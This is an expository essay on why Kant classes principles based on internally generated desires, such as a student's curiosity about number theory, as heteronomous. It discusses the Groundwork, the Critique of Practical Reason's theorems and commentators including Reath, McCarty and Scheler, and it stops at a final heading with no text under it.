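# Why internally generated desires still count as heteronomy on Kant's view

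## Kant's terms: will, maxim, law, autonomy and heteronomy

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) divided the principles people act on into those of autonomy and those of heteronomy. A will has autonomy when it is the source of its own law, and heteronomy when it takes its law from something else. The terms come from the Greek *nomos* (law), *autos* (self) and *heteros* (other). Before Kant, "autonomy" described states and peoples free of foreign rule. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he applied the word to individual persons and also brought its opposite into ethics. Richard McCarty, a philosopher at East Carolina University, describes this change in About the Groundwork's *Autonomy and Heteronomy* (2016), a page of his online commentary.

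Kant draws the line between self and other in a different place from where most people would now draw it. Suppose a woman sits up all night over a problem in number theory, with no exam or fee at stake, simply because she wants to know the answer. Kant classes her principle, "study this because it fascinates me", as heteronomous, along with "study because the exam is on Friday", even though by ordinary standards her conduct is about as self-directed as conduct gets. He is judging the kind of principle she has, not claiming that she is a slave to her curiosity or that she should have stopped. His classification depends on a handful of terms that he uses more narrowly than people ordinarily do.

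(Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition. The *Groundwork* is in volume 4, so 4:441 is page 441 of that volume; the *Critique of Practical Reason* is in volume 5.)

### Will, maxim and law

Kant writes at 4:412 that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being has "the faculty to act in accordance with the representation ..." (Allen Wood's translation). This faculty is the will, which Kant equates with practical reason on the same page. A person who thinks "one pays one's debts" and pays is acting on a principle, whereas a stone falls by the law of gravity without any idea of it. A person's will is therefore her capacity to act on principles, not the sum of what she wants. Her wants, tastes and moods are hers, but a want is at most something a principle can be based on.

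A maxim is the principle a person actually acts on, and so far it is valid only for that person. Kant's example at 5:19 is a man who makes it his rule to avenge every injury. In the note to 4:421, Kant explains that a maxim can reflect facts about the person who holds it, including ignorance and inclination. The student's maxim might be "When a question grips me, I stay with it until I have the answer."

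A practical law is a principle of action that is necessarily valid for every rational being. One example is "You ought not to lie," which Kant insists at 4:389 would also hold for rational beings who were not human. A person can adopt a law as her maxim, and Kant's test for a maxim, given at 4:421, is whether she can will it as a universal law.

Human beings do not always do what reason requires, so practical laws take the form of an "ought" for them, which Kant calls an imperative. A perfectly good will would need no imperatives (4:414). A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something one wills. Kant's example at 5:20 is the advice to work and save in youth so as not to want in old age. The advice is good, but a man may set it aside if he has other resources or doesn't expect to grow old. A categorical imperative, such as the command not to make deceitful promises, presents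 an action as necessary in itself, without reference to a further end. Kant argues at 4:420 that only a categorical imperative counts as a law, because anyone can escape a hypothetical precept by giving up the aim. The student's rule, "Work on, if you want to know how it comes out", is hypothetical, so it stops binding her once she no longer wants to know.

### Inclination, matter and form

An inclination is a habitual desire of the senses, which Kant contrasts with what reason requires. In the note to 4:413, he describes it as a dependence of desire on sensations and says that it always reveals a need. Besides appetites, inclinations include the love of honor and the pleasure a kind man gets from spreading joy around him (4:398). It is disputed whether a desire to know is also an inclination or is closer to reason.

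Kant uses the closely related term "self-love" to mean the principle of making one's own happiness the highest ground of choice, not vanity or greed. Someone who judges every plan by how much enjoyment it promises over a lifetime is following this principle.

Kant uses the term "determining ground" for whatever settles the will on a principle or an action. The shopkeeper at 4:397 charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for fair dealing is good for trade, and that advantage is his determining ground. Another shopkeeper might charge the same price because honesty requires it, which would be a different determining ground.

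Most of the later argument depends on the distinction between the matter and the form of a principle. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant defines the matter as an object whose realization a person desires (5:21). An object in this broad sense can be a sum of money, a state of affairs, or one's own knowledge of how a proof ends, so the student who wants only to understand still has an object. The form is the principle's fitness or unfitness to be a universal law, which is what remains when one sets the object aside.

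Kant distinguishes the matter of a maxim from its form with an example at 5:27. A man has made it his maxim to increase his fortune by every safe means. He holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. The matter of his maxim is wealth. To examine its form, the man asks what would follow if everyone were allowed to deny a deposit that nobody can prove. He finds that such a law would destroy itself, since there would be no more deposits. He can reach this result without asking how much he or anyone else likes money.

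A material principle is one whose determining ground is a desired object or result, as in "keep the deposit, because it will make me richer". A formal principle determines the will by its fitness to be universal law, whatever the person desires, as in "return it, because a license to keep it could not be a law for everyone". Kant holds that no material principle can be a practical law, but this claim needs a separate argument.

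A formal principle still has an object, and someone who acts on one can still want things. Kant writes at 5:34, in Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's translation, that "every volition must have an object, and therefore a matter". The question is only whether the object determines the will. Kant's example is the happiness of others, which two people can promote on principles of different kinds. One promotes it because the sight of suffering distresses him and he needs it to stop. The other promotes it because she wants help when she needs it, and sees that her maxim of seeking her own happiness could be a law only if it included everyone else's happiness.

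The student could be in either position, and an onlooker would see no difference. At 4:423 Kant argues that a rational being necessarily wills the development of its capacities. She might therefore stay up working on the same problem on the principle of cultivating her mind, whether or not the work fascinates her.

### Autonomy and heteronomy of the will

Kant first uses the terms "autonomy" and "heteronomy" at 4:432–433, while explaining why earlier moral philosophers had failed. They saw that duty subjects people to laws, but it did not occur to them that these laws could be both universal and of a person's own making. So they had to find some interest that would attach people to the law from outside, a reward or a threat, and every command they arrived at was conditional on that interest. Kant adds that the interest might be, in Wood's words, "one's own interest or someone else's". Heteronomy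 therefore covered a person's own interests, and not only obedience to other people, from the page on which he introduced the term.

Kant defines autonomy at 4:440 as "the property of the will through which it is a law to itself" (Wood's translation), and adds in parentheses that this holds independently of any properties the objects of volition may have. A will would not meet this condition if its law varied with what it wanted, so that lovers of number theory had one law and lovers of horses another.

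Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, read Kant's autonomy as acting as if one were giving universal laws through one's maxims. They deny that he meant doing as one pleases, although "a law to itself" can suggest this and "autonomy" often means something close to it in current English. On their reading, autonomy concerns particular moral laws, such as the ban on lying. They hold that nothing legislates the supreme principle of morality, not even the self, because it is the basic principle of practical reason. If they are right, a principle that is not self-legislated is not always heteronomous. This exception does not cover the student's maxim, which is not a basic principle of reason.

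Commentators also disagree about which self gives the law. Thorpe and Demirli (2024), in *Three aspects of Kantian Autonomy*, report Onora O'Neill's view that the lawgiver is reason, and that it makes little sense to speak of individual agents as legislating. They themselves think that individuals do legislate, but as fellow citizens, making laws that bind others as well as themselves. The curious student does not give the law on either view, because "Study because it fascinates me" is not reason's principle, and she isn't proposing it as a law for people whom the subject bores.

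Kant defines heteronomy on the next page (4:441). The will can look for what should determine it in the fitness of its own maxims to be universal laws. If it looks anywhere else, heteronomy results. In Wood's translation, the will then "advances beyond itself" and "seeks the law in the constitution of any of its objects".

The hardest part of the definition is the phrase about the will going beyond itself. Kant means beyond the will, not beyond the person's body or mind. When the student decides at three in the morning whether to continue, she considers whether the problem is still open and whether it still interests her. If it turned out to be dull, her principle would require her to stop. Her rule therefore depends on what the object is like and how it strikes her. In that sense she has looked for her law in an object, even though she consulted nobody else and wanted only knowledge.

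Kant writes that the object gives the law only "through its relation to the will" (Wood again), and in the student's case that relation is her desire to know. Someone with no interest in number theory could have the same problem on the desk and have no such principle. Kant adds that the relation may rest on inclination or on representations of reason. So at 4:444 he counts the ideal of perfection, which is a rational idea and not a sensory pleasure, as another source of heteronomy. Anyone who argues that curiosity is not heteronomous because it is intellectual will have to address that passage.

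### Heteronomy of efficient causes

Kant uses "heteronomy" differently at 4:446, where he contrasts freedom with natural necessity and describes the latter as "a heteronomy of efficient causes" (Wood's translation). An efficient cause is whatever brings an effect about. In nature, Kant thinks, something else always determines the cause to act. A billiard ball sets another moving only because a cue or a third ball struck it first. In About the Groundwork's *Freedom of the Will* (2015), McCarty describes a heteronomous cause as one "whose law of operation is imposed upon it", and he counts every natural cause as heteronomous.

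Things without a will, such as magnets and thunderstorms, also have heteronomy of this kind. Heteronomy of the will, which Kant discusses at 4:441, is possible only for a being that acts on principles, because it consists in basing a principle on the wrong sort of ground.

Confusing the two senses of heteronomy produces bad arguments. One is that the student's principle must be heteronomous because her curiosity has causes in her upbringing and her brain. At 4:453 Kant says that if people were merely parts of the sensible world, all human actions would fall under the heteronomy of nature, and he makes no exception for a promise kept from duty. If having natural causes were enough to make a principle heteronomous, the distinction at 4:441 would no longer separate the conscientious person from the curious one. It is also a mistake to defend curiosity on the ground that nothing outside the student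 set it off, because the definition at 4:441 concerns what a principle rests on, not where a desire came from.

The two senses are connected. At 5:33 Kant describes heteronomy of the power of choice (Abbott writes "elective will") as "dependence on the physical law that we should follow some impulse or inclination". A person who bases her principle on a desire lets nature, which gave her the desire, determine what she pursues. Her reason then only works out how to get it. A rational being can therefore put itself under a law of nature by adopting a principle, whereas a billiard ball is under such laws without adopting anything.

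### What Kant applies the word to

Modern writers often speak of heteronomous actions, as Henry Sidgwick did in 1888. Christine Korsgaard (1996) gives the example of one person who pays taxes heteronomously, to escape a penalty, and another who pays them autonomously, because it is right. Barbara Herman (2007) describes a standard view on which a will "or its act" is heteronomous when the will identifies with sensible desire.

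McCarty thinks this misreads Kant. He argues that Kant applied the words "autonomous" and "heteronomous" to wills and principles, never to single actions. He cites Thomas Hill, who wrote in 1992 that "autonomous" and "heteronomous" action are not Kant's expressions, and that they wrongly suggest a person loses her autonomy while she satisfies an innocent desire. Korsgaard rests her reading on the definition at 4:441. McCarty answers that Kant is discussing rival principles of morality there, so the sentence explains what makes a principle heteronomous. He admits that Kant wasn't clear enough for the text to settle the matter. He also argues that Kant didn't need the extra label, since the *Groundwork* already distinguishes between acting from duty and acting from inclination.

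Kant's wording better supports Hill and McCarty. He counts principles as heteronomy at 4:433, the heading at 4:441 is about the will, and at 4:444 he calls a rule nothing but heteronomy. Andrews Reath's milder view, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), is that autonomy is primarily a feature of persons, but an action can be autonomous in a derivative sense if a self-given principle guides it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Reath's account also requires classifying the principle before the action.

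McCarty goes further in *Freedom of the Will*, arguing that autonomy and heteronomy describe a human being as a whole, so nobody is autonomous at one time and heteronomous at another. This reading fits 4:446 and 4:453, which concern two ways of regarding a person. It fits 5:33 less well, because heteronomy there depends on the basis of a given maxim, and people have many maxims. His claim matters mainly for whether someone who acts on a desire is still free and responsible, and we can classify principles without it.

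Strictly speaking, a desire is neither heteronomous nor autonomous, because those terms apply to wills and principles. We can instead ask which principle a person is acting on, and whether the desired object determined her will to adopt it. The student's curiosity may be equally strong on both of the nights described above. On the first night, her principle is heteronomous because it lapses if her fascination does. On the second, she would have worked even without the curiosity, which only made the hours pleasant, because she held that a rational being should cultivate its mind. Kant doubts that she could always tell which principle she was acting on. He writes at 4:407 that even the most strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers a person's hidden incentives.

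"Heteronomous desire" can still serve as shorthand for a desire whose object someone has made the basis of a principle. The term assumes a being that can have principles. Anything without that capacity can be heteronomous only in the way a billiard ball is, by being moved by outside causes.

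## Why a principle that depends on a desired object cannot be a practical law

Kant argues against material principles in the first chapter of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, which he sets out as a definition followed by theorems. Theorem I (5:21) is that no principle resting on a desired object can be a practical law. Theorem II, which brings all material principles under self-love, adds a claim about pleasure that the argument below does not need. In Theorem III (5:27) Kant concludes that a law must determine the will by its form, and in Theorem IV (5:33) he ties this result to autonomy.

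### The argument in steps

Put together, the three theorems make one argument:

1. A practical law is valid necessarily for the will of every rational being.
2. A material principle binds a person only if she desires its object.
3. Only experience can show whether someone desires a given object, and one rational being may desire what another does not.
4. So no material principle is a practical law (Theorem I).
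5. Either the matter of a principle or its form determines the will.
6. So a practical law determines the will by its form (Theorem III).
7. When the matter determines the will, desire sets the aim and the will works out only how to reach it.
8. So in that case the will does not give itself the law (Theorem IV).

Step 1 comes from the definition at 5:19 and does not assert that any practical laws exist. Kant says there that if pure reason cannot determine the will, all practical principles are mere maxims. Someone who thinks morality is an illusion can therefore accept everything down to step 4.

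Kant limits Step 2 to cases where the desire "precedes the practical rule" and is the condition of adopting it. A woman who has promised to look after her neighbor's garden may come to want the garden to flourish, but she wants this because of a principle she already holds, so Theorem I does not apply to her case.

Step 3 has two parts. Nobody can tell from the mere idea of an object whether it will please a given person, displease her or leave her indifferent. A description of an unsolved problem in number theory, for example, doesn't settle whether its reader will find it gripping. People also differ in what they are susceptible to. Kant concludes at 5:21–22 that such a principle may serve as a maxim for the person who has the susceptibility, "but not as a law even to him". On Kant's view, the curious student doesn't have even a private law, binding only on her, because a rule she could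 escape by losing interest lacks necessity for her too.

van Berkel (2015), in *Kant's Logic in the Critique of Practical Reason*, reconstructs Theorem I as a formal proof. He takes an arbitrary principle whose determining ground is an object of desire. He infers that the principle depends on the constitution of the particular being who holds it, and from this that it lacks the necessity of a law. At no point does the proof mention what the object is. It works equally well for wealth, a neighbor's welfare or the solution of an equation, which is why a noble object cannot rescue a material principle.

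Steps 5 and 6 proceed by elimination. Either the object of a principle is the determining ground of the will, in which case Theorem I applies, or something else in the principle is. Without the object, only the principle's fitness to be universal law is left. Van Berkel reads this result as a necessary condition: anyone who thinks of her maxim as a law must think of its form as what determines her will. It does not yet show that this form has authority over anyone.

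Andrews Reath makes this criticism himself, although he defends Kant. In *Formal principles and the form of a law*, he says that Kant explains why principles resting on a contingent interest lack necessity, but gives no clear positive account of why formal principles have it. To supply one, Reath proposes that the formal principle of an activity is the rule a person must follow to engage in that activity at all. A person who followed no rules of logic, for example, would not be thinking, even badly. If the moral law is related to willing from reason as logic is to thought, it binds everyone who wills from reason, whatever else they want.

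Reath acknowledges two difficulties with the comparison. People make mistakes in addition while still adding, so a rule that constitutes an activity must somehow guide even the attempts that break it. It is also unclear whether making choices necessarily involves willing from reason alone. Reath doubts that Kant could prove this of every agent, and thinks that by 1788 Kant had mostly stopped trying. In the *Critique* Kant relies on a "fact of reason" (5:31), which Reath understands as people's everyday recognition that moral concerns have authority over them, even against powerful opposing reasons.

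### A desire that everyone shared

One possible objection to step 3 is that all rational beings might share some desire, so that a principle based on it would hold for all of them. Kant replies at 5:26 that even if all finite rational beings agreed about what pleases them, and even about the means of getting it, "this unanimity itself would be only contingent". A law has to hold for any rational being there could be, and such agreement is only a fact about those that happen to exist.

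If every rational being happened to be curious, the principle "find things out, because you want to know" would apply to each of them, but only because of her own curiosity. It would not apply to a rational being who lacked curiosity, such as an all-knowing being with nothing left to find out.

Even if our nature made a shared desire unavoidable rather than accidental, Kant thinks a principle based on it would have the wrong sort of necessity. Our actions would follow from our inclinations as inevitably as we yawn when we see others yawn. A person who catches a yawn isn't following a rule, and nobody would reproach her for failing to catch it. Kant would rather say that there are no practical laws at all, only advice on how to serve our desires, than call such a principle a law.

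Happiness is a harder case, because Kant himself writes at 5:25 that every finite rational being necessarily wishes to be happy. He answers that "happiness" is only a general name for whatever would satisfy a given person. One person may find it in travel and another in staying at home, and either may later change their mind. The shared wish for happiness therefore yields no shared principle of action. Taking everyone's happiness as the object would not help, he adds at 5:36, since people would still have to judge from experience what promotes it, and their rules would hold in most cases but not all.

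Two people can also want the same thing and be enemies for that reason. At 5:28 Kant recalls the pledge of Francis I of France that whatever his brother Charles (the Emperor Charles V) wanted, he wanted too. Both wanted Milan. This point has less force against curiosity, because two people can learn how a proof ends without either depriving the other, unless each wants to be first. Curiosity is excluded because the desire is contingent. An aim that no agent could lack would not be contingent in this way, so the reply about unanimity does not by itself exclude such an aim.

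### The object of a will and the condition of a principle

Kant grants that every volition has an object, and Reath explains why it must. A commitment to act only on principles that could be laws gives a person nothing specific to will until she applies it to her circumstances, such as a debt that has fallen due or a stranger who needs help. The matter of her principle specifies what she is to do, and its form is her reason for doing it. A principle becomes unfit to be a law only when its matter is also its condition, so that it would no longer hold for her if she stopped wanting the object.

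One man may promote the happiness of others out of sympathy, and another on principle. The sympathetic man needs others to be happy, but Kant says at 5:34 that he cannot assume this need in every rational being, and "not at all in God", who has no needs. A principle based on this need therefore cannot be a practical law, even if it is kind.

The other man starts from his own happiness, and may suppose that every finite being wants its own happiness too. A law cannot single him out, so his maxim can be a law only if it includes the happiness of others. He arrives at the happiness of others by restricting his maxim, whereas the sympathetic man started from it. In Kant's words, the form of law is "a reason for adding this matter to the will, not for presupposing it".

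The inference skips a step, because a rule that everyone should look after himself and help nobody also treats everyone alike. To exclude that rule, Kant needs his point in the *Groundwork* (4:423) that a person cannot will such a world, since he would be willing away the help he will sometimes want. A want therefore has a place in the reasoning, but its role is to help show which maxims could be laws. It is not the second man's reason for helping, since he would have the same reason on a day when he needed nothing from anybody.

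Kant's example at 5:35 comes closer to curiosity. Someone recommends a man as a steward and praises his good taste. The man takes pleasure in enlarging his knowledge, talking with instructive company and even helping the poor, rather than in money or coarse indulgence. The recommender adds that the man would use other people's money for these purposes as if it were his own, provided he could do so undetected. Kant says we would think the recommender was joking or out of his mind. Although the steward's objects are admirable, his principle rests only on his wanting them, so it contains nothing to stop him when theft is the easiest way to get them.

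A student may study number theory because it fascinates her and still be ready to leave her problem at once if her sister telephones from the hospital. Reath, following Barbara Herman, allows that the form of law can act as a limiting condition on choices like hers. She would have given up her plan to study if she had found it impermissible, so in an extended sense the plan's fitness to be law is among her reasons. Her maxim of studying number theory still depends on her fascination, since no law requires anyone to study number theory, but the limit she observes does not depend on what she wants. Kant's argument is only against letting curiosity decide what she may do.

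### Must whatever is material be empirical?

So far the argument has treated every principle that depends on a desired object as based on someone's contingent interest. Reath points out that many philosophers would reject this description of their views. Christian Wolff thought that perfection is good in itself, and Samuel Clarke thought that some actions fit their circumstances as a matter of eternal truth. If values like these give reasons to anyone able to appreciate them, a principle could have a matter and still be a law.

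Reath gives two replies on Kant's behalf. The first is that people can reject many of these supposed values without obvious irrationality. The second, deeper reply is that a theorist who begins from a value can only present it for us to consider. Someone who takes an interest in it has a reason to pursue it. To show that an indifferent person ought to take an interest too, the theorist needs a principle that already binds her whatever her interests are. That principle would itself be a practical law, so he can't derive a practical law from the value without already having one. His opponents can ask in return why anyone ought to heed the moral law. The Kantian must then answer that it is the constitutive rule of willing from reason, and the second reply is only as strong as that claim.

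Max Scheler, in *Der Formalismus in der Ethik und die Materiale Wertethik* (published in 1913 and 1916, reissued in 2014), presses the objection further. Scheler (1874–1928) was a phenomenologist, a philosopher who tries to describe things just as experience presents them. He agrees with much of Kant, and writes that Kant refuted, once and for all, every ethics that begins by asking what the highest good is or what final end all striving has. But he calls Kant's system a colossus of steel and bronze that blocks the way to a concrete doctrine of moral values that would not depend on psychological or historical experience. In his view, Kant wrongly assumed that whatever is a priori, or knowable without evidence from particular cases, must be formal.

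The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011) explains how Scheler thought such knowledge was possible. We perceive the beauty of a painting by feeling it, much as we perceive its colors by seeing them. In feeling, we also perceive some kinds of value as higher than others, in an order that rises from pleasure through utility, vitality and culture to holiness. The value of a particular thing varies, so a cow has a different value for a Hindu than for a rancher. But Scheler thinks that the order does not vary, and that everyone ought to prefer the higher value to the lower. We find this order in experience without inferring it from a survey, much as a person must have seen colors to know that orange lies between red and yellow, but does not need to count examples.

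If Scheler is right, step 3 is false, and Kant does little to defend it against opponents like him. At 5:29 Kant states without argument that the matter of a law can only be given empirically. His argument at 5:21 covers objects that move us through the pleasure we expect from them, but Scheler denies that feeling a value is the same as feeling pleasure.

Kantians can ask what Scheler would say to a rational being who felt no such order of values. He might call her blind to value, but a color-blind man is not irrational, and a principle that binds only people with the right sensitivity does not bind every rational being. This reply may not trouble Scheler, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thought that a moral demand calls on me in particular and not merely on anyone. He then rejects part of Kant's definition of a law, not only what Kant infers from it. He also has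 to explain how to settle a dispute between two people who feel the order differently, and appealing to the depth of their feelings doesn't look promising.

Oliva Rioboó (2025), in *La noción de materia en la crítica de Max Scheler al formalismo*, asks whether Scheler's ethics ends in a formalism of its own. There is some ground for the suspicion, since the rule that the holy comes before the useful does not determine whether a particular thing, such as a cow, is holy. Even if Scheler were completely right, he might save the principle "study this, because understanding is a higher value than comfort", but not the student's principle on the first of her two nights, which rested on her fascination rather than on the rank of understanding among values.

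### Why a principle that is not a law must come from outside the will

Even if Theorem I is true, it may not seem to follow that something other than the will supplies every material principle. Nobody dictated the student's maxim to her, and a rule can surely be her own without being valid for everyone else.

Kant grants part of this. He speaks of principles that a man makes for himself, and says that a practical rule is always a product of reason (5:20). But when desire sets the aim, the will contributes "only the precept how rationally to follow pathological law" (5:33). ("Pathological" here means dependent on how things affect us, not related to illness.) The student can reason that she should try small cases first and keep away from the telephone. But these steps are worth taking only because the problem fascinates her, and her will did not produce that fascination.

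The move from step 7 to step 8 therefore assumes, without stating it, that a will gives itself a principle only if the principle's authority comes from willing alone. Reath's account shows why only a formal principle could meet this condition. A rule that constitutes an activity arises from the nature of the activity, so it applies to anyone engaged in the activity without requiring a further interest. The full reason for acting on a material principle, by contrast, must include what the particular person likes. On this account, the authority of the student's principle depends on an interest she might not have had, which explains both why the principle is not a law and why her will does not give it to itself.

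Critics will find the premise too demanding, and one of Reath's own examples supports them. He imagines wanting to know more about nature because he finds it stimulating. His aptitudes and past experiences causally explain this interest, but he also judges that learning about nature is worthwhile, treats an opportunity to learn as a reason, and chooses accordingly. Reath concludes that norms, not causes, govern the choice, and that it shows "a not uninteresting form of freedom". He then imagines studying nature out of a commitment to make good use of his faculties, and says that his reasons are independent of influences specific to him only in this second case. A critic can accept all of this and still say that Reath governs himself in both cases.

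Korsgaard is broadly on Kant's side, but she thinks he misunderstood the authority of practical principles, particularly the hypothetical imperative, and that this error affects his arguments in both the *Groundwork* and the *Critique*. In any case, hypothetical imperatives involve more reason than their contrast with law suggests, because every rational being must take the necessary means to her end or give up the end, whatever she happens to want. Kant can accept this without abandoning Theorem IV, since the student's end would still come from her desire.

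Whether Theorem IV holds depends on what it means for a will to be a law to itself. Kant's definition at 4:440 requires independence from the properties of any object, and a will that takes its aim from a desired object lacks that independence. To resist his conclusion, a critic has to argue that a will can depend on an object in some way and still give itself the law. The most natural argument is that the desire comes from inside the person and is as much her own as her reason is.

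## Why an inner source does not make a law self-given

Kant knew that people's desires come from inside them. Near the end of the second part of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:444), he describes a will that takes its rule from something it wants, and he traces the wanting to the person's own constitution. Yet he calls the impulse behind it "alien". His reasons for using that word for something internal explain what he means by a law from outside.

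### The alien impulse

On the first of her two nights, the student of number theory keeps away from the telephone because she wants the solution. Kant writes that in such a case "another law in my subject must therefore be taken as ground" (Wood's translation), a law by which I necessarily want the thing. For the student, that law might be that a mind built like hers, faced with an unsolved problem of this sort, wants to solve it.

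A law of that kind only describes her behavior. A psychologist could discover it by watching her and use it to predict how she will spend her evenings. But she can know that puzzles absorb her and still wonder whether to let this one keep her up. She needs a different kind of principle to settle that, one about what she ought to do. Kant says that the law in the subject itself needs an imperative to limit the maxim.

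So in his view "it is really nature that would give the law", and such a law, known only from experience, lacks the necessity that a practical law must have. He concludes that the will does not give itself the law, "but rather an alien impulse gives it by means of the subject's nature". The impulse is alien even though no other person imposes it. The object can move the student only because her constitution responds to it, so Kant's description of heteronomy already includes desires with an inner source.

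Kant clearly did not think that a desire escapes heteronomy by being intellectual. He says that the constitution that responds to the object may be that of sensibility, with its inclinations and tastes, or that of understanding and reason. According to Wood's notes, Kant rewrote this clause. In 1785 it mentioned the satisfaction that reason takes "in perfection in general", which was the doctrine of a particular school. The 1786 edition refers instead to a faculty that, because of the particular way its nature is arranged, takes satisfaction in exercising itself on an object. The new wording covers something much more ordinary, enjoying the use of one's mind, and it fits the student at three in the morning almost exactly. But Kant did not explain the change, and the surrounding argument is still about perfection, so one revised clause is too little evidence for a theory of curiosity.

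Kant makes a similar point earlier, at 4:425, where he warns against deriving the moral principle from human nature. His list of unsuitable sources includes the natural predisposition of humanity, feelings and propensities, and even "a particular direction of human reason". Suppose that human reason, unlike the reason of other beings, tended to trace everything to a single cause. This tendency would be intellectual, inborn and shared by every human being. Kant would say that it could give us a maxim and a strong propensity to follow that maxim, but not a law, because the tendency is particular to human beings.

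A few lines later, Kant says that philosophy must sustain its own laws and not act as the herald of laws that "an implanted sense or who knows what tutelary nature whispers to it" ("tutelary" means acting as a guardian). An implanted sense is about as internal as a source can be. Kant allows that its promptings may be better than nothing, but he objects that someone who relies on them only passes on a law instead of giving it, even though it comes from within.

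### Kant's table of material principles

In the second *Critique* (5:40), Kant sorts every material principle that could serve as the foundation of morality into a table. The *Groundwork* had divided such principles into empirical and rational ones. In the table, he calls these groups subjective and objective, and divides each into internal and external principles.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
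| **Subjective** | Physical feeling (Epicurus); moral feeling (Hutcheson) | Education (Montaigne); the civil constitution (Mandeville) |
| **Objective** | Perfection (Wolff and the Stoics) | The will of God (Crusius and other theological moralists) |

Three of the six entries in the table are external, as most people would expect under heteronomy. The French essayist Michel de Montaigne represents the view that morality comes from upbringing, Bernard Mandeville the view that it comes from the political order, and the German philosopher Christian August Crusius the view that it comes from God's commands. The other three entries are internal. Epicurus based conduct on pleasure, Francis Hutcheson on a moral sense that approves of virtue, and Wolff on perfecting oneself. Kant says that the table covers every possible case except the formal principle, which therefore belongs in neither the internal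 nor the external column. If autonomy meant only taking one's rule from within, Epicurus, Hutcheson and Wolff would have been teaching it, and Kant would have had no reason to list them with Montaigne, Mandeville and Crusius.

Kant also rejects Hutcheson's moral feeling as the source of the law, though it seems the strongest candidate because it is inside the person and its object is virtue itself. He concedes at 4:442–443 that this theory honors virtue more than one that recommends it for its advantages. But he objects that feelings differ in degree without limit, so they supply no common standard, and nobody can judge validly for others by his own feelings. In the *Critique* he adds that only someone who already recognizes the authority of duty can be pleased at having done it or tormented at having failed. In Abbott's translation, a man must be "at least half honest" even to form an idea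 of such feelings, so they can't be what gives duty its authority.

Perfection is a harder entry to understand, since Kant classes it as objective and says that only reason can form the concept. He explains at 5:41 that perfection in a practical sense is a thing's fitness for all sorts of purposes, which in a human being is "nothing but talent and, what strengthens or completes this, skill". But fitness for purposes can't motivate someone who has no purpose. A woman who trains her memory gets better at learning languages, winning at cards and keeping false accounts, but her skill gives her a reason to do any of these only if she already has an end that it serves. According to Kant, an end that comes before the practical rule is always empirical, and people cultivate talents for the sake of such ends because talents bring advantages in life. So although the concept of perfection comes from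 reason, it can determine the will only with the help of an empirical end.

This account of skill is too narrow. Some people want mastery and care little for what it brings them. Kant's remark about the advantages of life doesn't describe a chess player who would give up prizes and company to play better. He would have to say that mastery is itself the object she desires, and rely on 4:444, where the satisfaction of exercising a faculty is enough for heteronomy. Both passages are needed to cover people who want skill for its uses and people who want it for itself.

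They do not cover everyone who works at a skill. At 4:423, Kant says we have a duty to develop our capacities because they are serviceable for all kinds of possible aims, which is nearly the phrase he uses to dismiss perfection at 5:41. The difference is whether a practical principle comes first. In the later passage, he says that without an "antecedent independent practical principle", agreement with God's will can move us only through hope of happiness. The same condition applies to talent. On her second night the student already had such a principle, because she had asked whether she could will a world in which everybody let their talents rust.

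### The turnspit and the thinking automaton

Kant writes most vividly about inner causes later in the *Critique*, when he discusses free will (5:94–101). He asks how a man who commits a theft could have left it undone if each of his actions follows by natural law from what came before, and the past is no longer in his power.

Kant rejects the view, held by some philosophers before him, that an action is free when its causes lie within the agent. On this view, a man acts freely when his own ideas and desires move him, just as a projectile moves freely in flight because nothing is pushing it any longer, or a clock moves freely because it moves its own hands. Kant calls this "a wretched subterfuge". For the freedom on which responsibility depends, he says, it doesn't matter whether the causes are inside or outside the subject, or whether the inner ones are instincts or thoughts of reason. If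 the causes arose from an earlier state, and that state from a still earlier one, they are out of the agent's power when he has to act.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz distinguished a material automaton, moved by matter, from a spiritual automaton, moved by ideas. Kant replies that the freedom of a spiritual automaton would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. A few pages later he imagines people as figures like those of the eighteenth-century French automaton builder Jacques de Vaucanson, with God as the craftsman. Self-consciousness would make such a figure "a thinking automaton". The nearest causes of its movements, and a long series of causes behind those, would be internal, but "the last and highest is found in a foreign hand".

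Kant's argument doesn't require the foreign hand in his example. He says at 5:94 that even if a person's whole existence were independent of God and of every other foreign cause, this would not turn natural necessity into freedom. This is puzzling, because if all the causes of my action are in me and nobody else set them in motion, it is unclear what I have lost.

Colin McLear's *On the Transcendental Freedom of the Intellect* (2020) explains why Kant treats some inner causes as alien. McLear grants that Kant's stated reason, that nobody can affect the past, would hardly persuade a follower of Leibniz, who could reply that those past causes were also the agent's own. The underlying reason, he thinks, is that a person controls an act only when its ground depends on the capacity she exercises in it. Suppose a student infers that a number is odd because it is a prime greater than two. Her ground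 is that she sees the conclusion follow, and nobody can say what that seeing is without mentioning her capacity to infer. If she had written down the same conclusion because she was tired, the cause would still have been hers, but it would have been independent of that capacity. McLear argues that Kant counts such causes among the "alien influences" of 4:448 because they are alien to the capacity, even though they belong to the person.

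This is a reconstruction, since at 5:96–97 Kant mentions only time and what is no longer in the subject's control. But it gives "alien" a single sense that fits both the discussion of freedom and the impulse at 4:444.

The turnspit doesn't prove that curiosity is heteronomous, since natural causes also lie behind a promise kept out of duty. Kant's way of reconciling freedom with natural necessity doesn't separate formal principles from material ones either. He holds that natural necessity governs a person only as she appears in time, and that the same person, as she is in herself, is free. At 5:98 he applies this to wrongdoing: a rational being can rightly say of every unlawful act that he could have left it undone. So the thief is free even though he acted on a heteronomous principle. Reath likewise treats autonomy as a component and necessary condition of freedom, not quite the same property,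 although Kant himself tends to identify the two.

On McLear's reading, the student can think freely and still act on a heteronomous principle during the same night's work. Whenever she draws an inference because she sees that it follows, her intellect acts by its own laws. But the maxim on which she keeps working still depends on her fascination.

In the automaton passages, Kant denies that an inner cause is enough for freedom, just as he denies that an inner source is enough to make a law self-given. At 5:43 he connects the two topics, describing the sensible nature of rational beings as their existence under empirically conditioned laws and calling this heteronomy "from the point of view of reason".

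### What "outside" means

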